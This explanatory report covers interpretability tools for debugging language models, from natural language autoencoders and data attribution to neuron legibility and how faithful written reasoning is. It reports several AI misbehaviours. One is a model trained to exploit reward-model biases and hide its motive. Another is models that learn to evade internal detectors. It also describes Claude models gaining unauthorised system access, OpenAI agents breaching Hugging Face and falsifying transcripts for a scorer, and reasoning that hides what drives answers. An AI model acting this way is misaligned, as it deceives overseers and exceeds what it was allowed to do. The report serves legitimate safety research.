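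To get these figures, the researchers read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled, which was arbitrary, so they are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognised that it was being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected recognition less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning, apparently because the random tokens missed the relevant passage. The percentages fell, as expected, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

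### Finding a motive that researchers had planted

In an audit of a real model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score language models' answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so.

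The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% when it didn't, even with other tools for reading activations. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual quirks, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

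The autoencoders did not help when the auditor could search the early training data that contained the invented study. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. When it could search all the training data, it did worse because it tended to look in the later stages, and in this case the autoencoders did help.

The result comes with several other qualifications:

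- The auditor failed at least 85% of the time without the training data, even with the tool.
- An autoencoder that read a later layer didn't reveal the motive, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.
- The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had a good reason, since the old rules undervalued it, but the change also favoured their own tool.
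- Models with planted faults may be unrepresentative. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that regenerating the training data made three versions of one such model consistently harder to interpret and changed how the training methods ranked for interpretability.

### When the text is wrong

Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training.

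An auditor can catch these mistakes by looking at the original text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The model that writes the descriptions is also a black box, and its descriptions could include plausible information that the activation doesn't contain. A probe is much less able to add information, because it only does simple arithmetic on the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes in the descriptions were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They read the descriptions for themes and look for independent evidence before trusting them. Their error rates cover only claims about the text, so it is an assumption that the same rules work for claims about reasoning. Someone without their training could easily mistake a fluent sentence about what the model "suspects"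 for a finding rather than a lead.

The computation required also limits the tool to selected passages. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Predicting what training data will teach

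Goodfire, the company that built Rakuten's detector, starts from the training data instead. It studied preference training, in which a model is shown pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the kind its developers preferred. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the data, intermediate versions and training recipes for its Olmo language models. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

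Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran the pairs through a model before preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to see which learned features appeared in each response. They grouped related features, and grouped pairs on similar subjects. For each pair $i$ they calculated $u_i$, which is positive if the features appear more in the preferred response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They then compared the average inside a group of pairs, $B$, with the average elsewhere:

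$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_i]$$

Suppose the features concern refusals and average −0.4 for pairs that present a harmful request as fiction and +0.1 for other pairs. Then $\Delta$ is −0.5, and the researchers would predict that training will make the model refuse such requests less often.

They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For features tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, probably because some of those groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers measured the outcome with the same kind of learned features they had used for the predictions, on prompts from the same dataset. The 90% is therefore less impressive than an equally accurate forecast of behaviour on new prompts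 would be, though tests of the trained models' behaviour gave it some support.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes four of the problems that the method found:

| What training made the model do | Examples that Goodfire blamed | Effect of the best fix |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests presented as fiction | Pairs in which the preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses | More refusals of harmful requests, with much of the gain in general ability kept |
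| Invent web links | Requests for resources on sensitive topics | Fewer invented links, but still more than before training |
| Flatter users about nonsensical physics | Pseudo-profound physics questions | Slight reduction that could be chance |
| Write questionable fan fiction, such as scenes in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish | Pairs in which the preferred response writes the scene and the rejected one declines | Slight reduction that could be chance |

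### Fixing the data or the training

Developers can remove the blamed examples or change how the model learns from them. The most consistent fix for harmful requests was reward shaping, which changes the reward $r$ that training gives a response according to a score $s$ for how strongly the response shows some property:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

A positive $\lambda$ discourages the property and a negative one encourages it. Bhalla and colleagues tried this method on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

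Some fixes affected more than their target. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model also used fewer emojis and tables, though that may be welcome.

The examples that developers identify may also be only part of the cause. Removing the fan-fiction examples from the preference data did not fully solve the problem, and the researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in an earlier stage of training.

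The most direct test of whether training examples cause a behaviour is to remove them and retrain. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* did this with OLMo 2 7B, an Ai2 model that had learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing the examples flagged by a probe reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels had been wrong.

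Using readings of a model's internals to train it may also make those readings less reliable. According to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a model that loses reward whenever a detector finds bad "thoughts" may learn to have them where the detector can't find them. The post leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids this. Bhalla and colleagues found something similar on a small scale with one of their methods, which adjusted the model's internal representation of refusal during training. Afterwards, the same adjustment had less effect. Removing bad examples is safer in this respect, because training then doesn't reward the model for getting around a detector.

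These methods require access to the training data. Ai2 publishes every stage of training, so the researchers could change one part and measure the effect. A bank that uses a closed model can't trace behaviour to the developer's data, but it could use the methods on examples it had collected to train its own open model.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

The largest developers are interested in buying this kind of help. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some as the work progresses.

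The safety organisation Apollo Research has a separate agreement with more specific terms. It will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Those terms don't necessarily apply to Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems fair, and it needn't make the debugging worse, but outsiders should not treat Goodfire's work as an independent audit.

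OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* gives Goodfire's valuation in an earlier funding round as $1.25 billion, and the reported price was at least four times that. OpenAI's interest is evidence of demand for explanations of model behaviour, but it doesn't show how well Goodfire's methods work.

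### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Similar incidents contributed to the Anthropic interpretability team's shift, announced on 3 December 2026, towards safety work that is useful now or within 6 to 18 months. Besides the concern about written reasoning, Lindsey points out that developers already need explainability tools to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape later models.

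Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic also blamed the models' tendency towards motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can find a misconfiguration by checking settings, but to explain the models' behaviour they need to know what influenced each decision, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

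Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. To explain it, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on models that recognise tests, where simply adjusting activations had worked better than complex methods.

### Comparison with ordinary debugging

Investigators of one of the most serious incidents of 2026 relied on ordinary methods. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mostly using about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than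 a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time.

Agents can falsify transcripts, a weakness that activations may not share. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they expected a scorer to read them. Reading the model's internals might have helped, but METR couldn't run the main model involved. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents over long tasks, so access to the model might not have been enough.

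Ordinary tests have also missed problems. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI learned of the problem from user reports after release. Goodfire presents this as a reason to look inside models, but the example doesn't show that any internal method would have caught the problem.

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. In Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 7B, filtering examples with a probe reduced harmful compliance more than filtering them with a language model judge. Once the probe was trained, it also cost a tenth as much to use. That is good evidence for probes when a developer already knows which behaviour to look for. Finding unexpected behaviour, such as the fan fiction, is harder. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the data would have to predict what another model will learn from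 it, whereas Goodfire's method measures this. This is reasonable, but a firm could test it cheaply by having a language model summarise each group of examples.

An engineer might have found the faulty data behind the Russian replies with a short script that looks for prompts whose replies are in a different language. The descriptions helped by suggesting where to look, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how long an engineer would have taken without them. They also didn't compare their measure of test recognition with asking the model whether a transcript came from a test. They argue that asking lets the model draw new inferences and relies on it to answer honestly. Both objections are sound, but a comparison would show how much they matter in practice.

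Internal methods may be particularly useful for the last step, checking a fix. Shone and Dunlap studied open models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. Developers using only an ordinary test might have concluded that the training had worked, because the models scored lower on questions about the subject.

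## Whether neurons and learned features are harder to understand in larger models

Engineers who debug a model through its neurons or learned features need to know what each one does. Recent evidence suggests that individual neurons are not necessarily harder to understand in larger models, though few studies have compared models that differ only in size. But a larger model has more neurons and uses more of them on each token, so the whole model takes much longer to understand.

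### How researchers score legibility

A neuron or learned feature is legible if people, or another model, can predict what activates it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of an image network and nine that barely activated it. They then predicted which of two new images would activate the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing gives 50%.

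Nobody can run that test on millions of units, so researchers now have language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the method that OpenAI introduced in 2023:

1. Collect passages on which the neuron is active.
2. Have a language model, the explainer, read them and write a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second model, the scorer, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other passages.
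4. Compare the predictions $\hat a_t$ with the true activations $a_t$.

The score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that the description was no help.

Paulo and colleagues also use tests that need less computation. In detection, the scorer only has to identify which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and has to determine whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. A description that gives the right word but not the contexts in which the unit responds to it can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

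All these scores depend as much on the description as on the unit. OpenAI found in 2023 that average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, so a low score may only mean that the explainer missed the pattern. The description also depends on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues report that an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a precise description that doesn't cover the weaker ones, but that one given the whole range may write a description too vague to be useful.

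Some units are easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a learned feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its description scored only 0.6 on detection, because no simple pattern in the input activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a similar example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, and someone who looked only at the inputs might well conclude that the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects.

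A high legibility score can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show a dead salmon reacting to photographs of people.) A legibility score therefore means more if researchers also report the score that the same method gives an untrained network.

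### Early comparisons

In the first large attempt to score neurons automatically, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Even by OpenAI's most generous measure, only about 1.7% were interpretable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at Goodfire. OpenAI also reported that the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain.

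The GPT-4 scores were some evidence that neurons are harder to understand in larger models, but a low score could mean either that a neuron is muddled or that it does something too subtle for GPT-4 to recognise in a few excerpts. Size also can't be the only cause of low scores. In another 2023 study, Anthropic scored the neurons of a tiny one-layer language model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

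Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference either.

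The 80% figure makes all nine networks look easier to understand than they are, because the two test images were the most and least activating ones available. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme images. The comparison is also a weak test of the effect of size, because the largest network was only 13 times the size of the smallest and most of the nine also differed in design or training.

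In work first published in 2024, Paulo and colleagues studied two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found learned features much easier to describe than neurons, even when they ignored all but the most active neurons. This supported the general view at the time that interpreting a language model required a sparse autoencoder. The two models are nearly the same size, so the comparison doesn't show whether neurons or learned features get harder to understand as models grow.

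### The theory of superposition

Most researchers explained these poor results for neurons by superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose each concept $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1, and $x_i$ is the strength with which it is present. The activations are then

$$h = \sum_i x_i d_i$$

and a later part of the network can read concept $j$ by calculating

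$$d_j\cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i\neq j} x_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. This sum is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with two neurons has room for only two such directions.

Three concepts can still share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as with $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the network computes 1 for it and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes the error. When the first two are present together, the network computes only half the correct strength for each. The arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three, so a person who looks at what activates it will see examples of all three mixed together.

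A network with many neurons has far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons, so it could in principle represent a great many concepts by giving each one its own direction. The theory doesn't clearly predict whether larger models are harder to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues expected that a larger network might be easier to understand because it could give more of its concepts their own unit. But a larger network also learns more concepts, which would take up some of the extra units.

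### Cammarata's argument

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons that had made the theory popular. Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network in which Cammarata and others had found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the design, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

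Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a large one, separate neurons cover particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect a network with too few neurons to mix cars with something unrelated. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), which summarizes the essay, mentions a harsher test in which Cammarata cut layers to very few neurons and they still seemed interpretable.

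InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the old network that did well in the 2023 study. The two results are hard to compare because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and relied on crowd workers, while Cammarata looked closely at the last layer. But Cammarata's experiment is the better test of size because the versions share a design.

Cammarata's explanation for neurons that still seem to have several functions is that they began with one and developed the others from it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of passages that activate the neuron might call them an arbitrary mixture.

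The most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for larger models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

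These percentages depend on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges. One is how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Another is which text the tool searches for context. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the percentage. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons, and even in those neurons the two jobs may be unrelated.

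The change from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed in between.

### Follow-up studies at Goodfire and Anthropic

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical study, published in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts that handle it. The model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although some mixed unrelated things. For instance, one neuron that mainly concerns Colorado has a rare second role related to tornadoes.

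Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from its description. Putting the simulated values in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that removing it had caused, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
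- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than the 73%, because a passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from random text. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be a better test. The 73% depends on the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Both results concern strong activations, which also have most of the effect on the output.

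The focus on strong activations may be one reason neurons look better here than in Paulo and colleagues' study. The descriptions also came from agents that could run experiments, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a language model read 40 short excerpts for each unit.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it activates, to the model's running activations, so they examined what neurons add as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

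In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that developers had trained further. These results are useful for debugging, but neither study reports a trend by model size.

Superposition may still occur in other parts of a network. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a typical language model compresses concepts in its running activations, the list $h$ that each layer reads and adds to, but not in its neurons. The list has much less room than the neurons, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a company can read individual neurons directly but still needs a sparse autoencoder, like the one in Rakuten's detector, to read $h$.

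Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which complicates any comparison by size. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee studied twelve models and found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models mix fewer concepts than neurons in ordinary models, and that the gap widens as each token uses a smaller share of the experts. So if neurons in a trillion-parameter model mix fewer concepts than those in a small ordinary one, the reason may be the design rather than the size.

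### Objections

Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism as well as praise. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays objections from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

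Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the later studies, which removed neurons and measured the effect. It is also close to Cammarata's own label, "a working hypothesis". Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how thousands of them combine to produce a recommendation to refuse a loan. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

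Nanda's reaction is understandable, since his team had already given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the neurons were tested on. A neuron may have one clear role in ordinary writing and do something else when the model reads gibberish, an attempt to get round its safety training, or a pattern that it has to learn from the prompt. This matters a good deal to companies because they often want an explanation precisely when a model has met an unusual input and gone wrong.

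### How long it would take to read every neuron

Even if every neuron were perfectly legible, somebody would still have to read them all. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 21,504 neurons each, according to its published configuration:

$$62 \times 21{,}504 = 1{,}333{,}248$$

At one minute per neuron, that is 22,221 hours, or about 12 years for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. The same calculation for three other open models gives:

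| Model | Parameters | Neurons | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 36,864 | 4 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1,333,248 | 12 years |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 1,638,400 | 15 years |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 47,327,232 | 438 years |

A minute is more than enough time to understand a neuron that responds to one city, but far too short for one that responds to a wider range of text, like the "do it yourself" neuron. It also leaves no time to work out how neurons interact, and Gemma 3 27B has nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons.

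In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest model has 100 times the parameters of the smallest but only 36 times the neurons, because each neuron in a larger model has more connections. Even so, a person who could examine every neuron in the smallest model in four months would need 12 years to do the same for the largest.

Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so even the 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

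Nobody needs to read the whole model to explain one output, because many neurons have little effect on any given token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons do matter, in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many of the strongest neurons it had to keep on each token so that the loss rose by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's study. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

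| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Comparing models within the same family gives the most direct evidence on size. A person spending one minute on each neuron would need about six weeks to read the neurons behind a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and more than two and a half years in the largest.

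The study's title claims more than its results support, because the study measures how many neurons a model uses and not how easy they are to understand. The study also casts doubt on one of Goodfire's figures. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons that the model kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. With a different rule, which ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

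These counts are for preserving nearly all of the model's ability to predict text. A narrow question can require far fewer neurons. In one test, about a hundred were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. An engineer investigating a specific complaint may therefore have a manageable number of neurons to examine, even in a large model, if a tool can find the relevant ones.

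### Learned features and their number

The person who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it learns. Paulo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 and 131,000 features per layer. Using the larger size in all 42 layers would give 5.5 million features, about nine times the model's number of neurons. At a minute per feature, one person working full-time would need 51 years to read them all.

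Larger dictionaries also contain more features that are rarely active. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in the 131,000-item dictionary were active at most 200 times, compared with about 10% in the smaller one. A rarely active feature gives an explainer few examples to work from. Many of the features may also be redundant, since according to Africa's summary, sparse autoencoders in Cammarata's work mostly found copies of existing neurons.

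Training a useful dictionary takes more data for a larger model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, but that Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of that model, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The collection took six hours on ten machines with eight processors each.

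Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used its features to change the model's written reasoning as it worked. The method can therefore be applied to a trillion-parameter model, and some of the features have recognisable effects. Researchers would have to score these features and a small model's using the same explainer, the same kinds of text and dictionaries of comparable size to find out whether they are equally easy to understand.

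### What automated description changes

Having a language model write the descriptions removes most of the labour. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their method costs \$200 per million features with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. At that price, describing every neuron in Gemma 3 27B would cost about \$270, and every neuron in Kimi K2 Thinking about \$9,500. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, had earlier estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 using previous methods.

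Paulo and colleagues also expect their cheap descriptions to miss features that depend on longer passages, because they gave the explainer excerpts of only 32 tokens. A large model that reads whole contracts may have many such features. Agents like Goodfire's can check a first guess by running experiments on each neuron, but this takes more work per neuron.

An engineer who spent three seconds reading each description would need about seven months for Gemma 3 27B and 22 years for Kimi K2 Thinking. In practice, the engineer would search the descriptions for a suspected cause, such as "refund policy" or "nationality". Searching works for models of any size, as long as the engineer knows what to look for and the explainer has used similar words, but it helps less with problems nobody expected.

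Another language model could read all the descriptions and report anything odd. The engineer would then be relying on one model's summary of another model's guesses about a third, and would need to check the reported neurons by switching them off and seeing whether the behaviour changed. The number of wrong descriptions also grows with the size of the model. If 99% of the descriptions for Kimi K2 Thinking were right, about 470,000 would still be wrong, and the engineer couldn't tell which ones from their wording.

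## Whether written reasoning explains less as models become more capable

Most people who use a language model never see an attribution score or a learned feature. The explanation they see is written reasoning, the text the model produces before its answer. It is in ordinary language however large the model is, so people can follow it without examining the model's neurons. But some recent models write less of it and have more control over its content, which has made it a poorer guide to what they do.

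### What users and testers see

Products often show a summary of the reasoning instead of the model's own text, and even professional model testers need special access to read the original. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days. Apollo Research could read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for two days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

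Reasoning summaries can also be missing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's API omitted up to 80% of them in long simulated cyberattacks.

The original text can mislead too. A model sometimes uses it to reach an answer, as when it writes down an intermediate result and uses it two lines later. But a model may also settle on an answer before it writes anything and then produce steps that support it. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good answers, and a model can give a good answer without accurately describing how it got there.

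Faithfulness therefore differs from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a given behaviour from the text. If a coding agent writes that it will cheat to make the tests pass, the reader learns about the cheating even if the text leaves out most of the computation.

### How researchers test it

In one kind of test, researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on those steps. However, a capable model may detect the mistake and work around it, which produces the same result as ignoring the text.

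Another kind of test plants a hint in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of example questions whose correct answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to answer (A) on the next question, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and left out the pattern.

The newest tests measure what a monitor, usually a second language model, can work out from the text. OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean²:

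$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything detects every real case but clears no clean ones, so it scores 0. One that detects 90% of real cases and clears 80% of clean ones scores 0.72.

A low score can be caused by the monitor. When OpenAI's researchers read the misses in one of their tests, they found that most occurred because the monitor and the grader differed on what counted, rather than because the model had hidden its reasoning.

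### Results by model size

The worry that written reasoning explains less in larger models goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without written reasoning. On most tasks, the larger models relied less on the reasoning. This is partly to be expected, because a model that can answer a question directly doesn't need the steps. The result therefore depends on how hard the questions are for each model, and harder questions might have made the large models rely on their reasoning more.

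*How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues, 2024) compared three sizes of Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The model wrote ten chains of reasoning for each question, and the software kept the one that best fitted the question and the answer.

| Measure | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Better result |
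|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed when the reasoning was paraphrased | 3.79% | 4.1% | 1.2% | Lower |
| Reasoning that ignored a decisive change to the question | 7.81% | 4.38% | 3.81% | Lower |
| Answers that changed when a mistake was inserted | 70.62% | 69.62% | 61.24% | Higher |
| Benefit to a small model trained on the reasoning | 15.97 | 6.16 | 16.97 | Higher |

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did best on three of the four measures, but only the measures in the second and third rows test faithfulness, and their results conflict. The model was the most likely to mention a change that mattered, which suggests its reasoning was more faithful. It was also the least likely to be affected by a mistake, which suggests its reasoning was less faithful and agrees with the 2023 finding.

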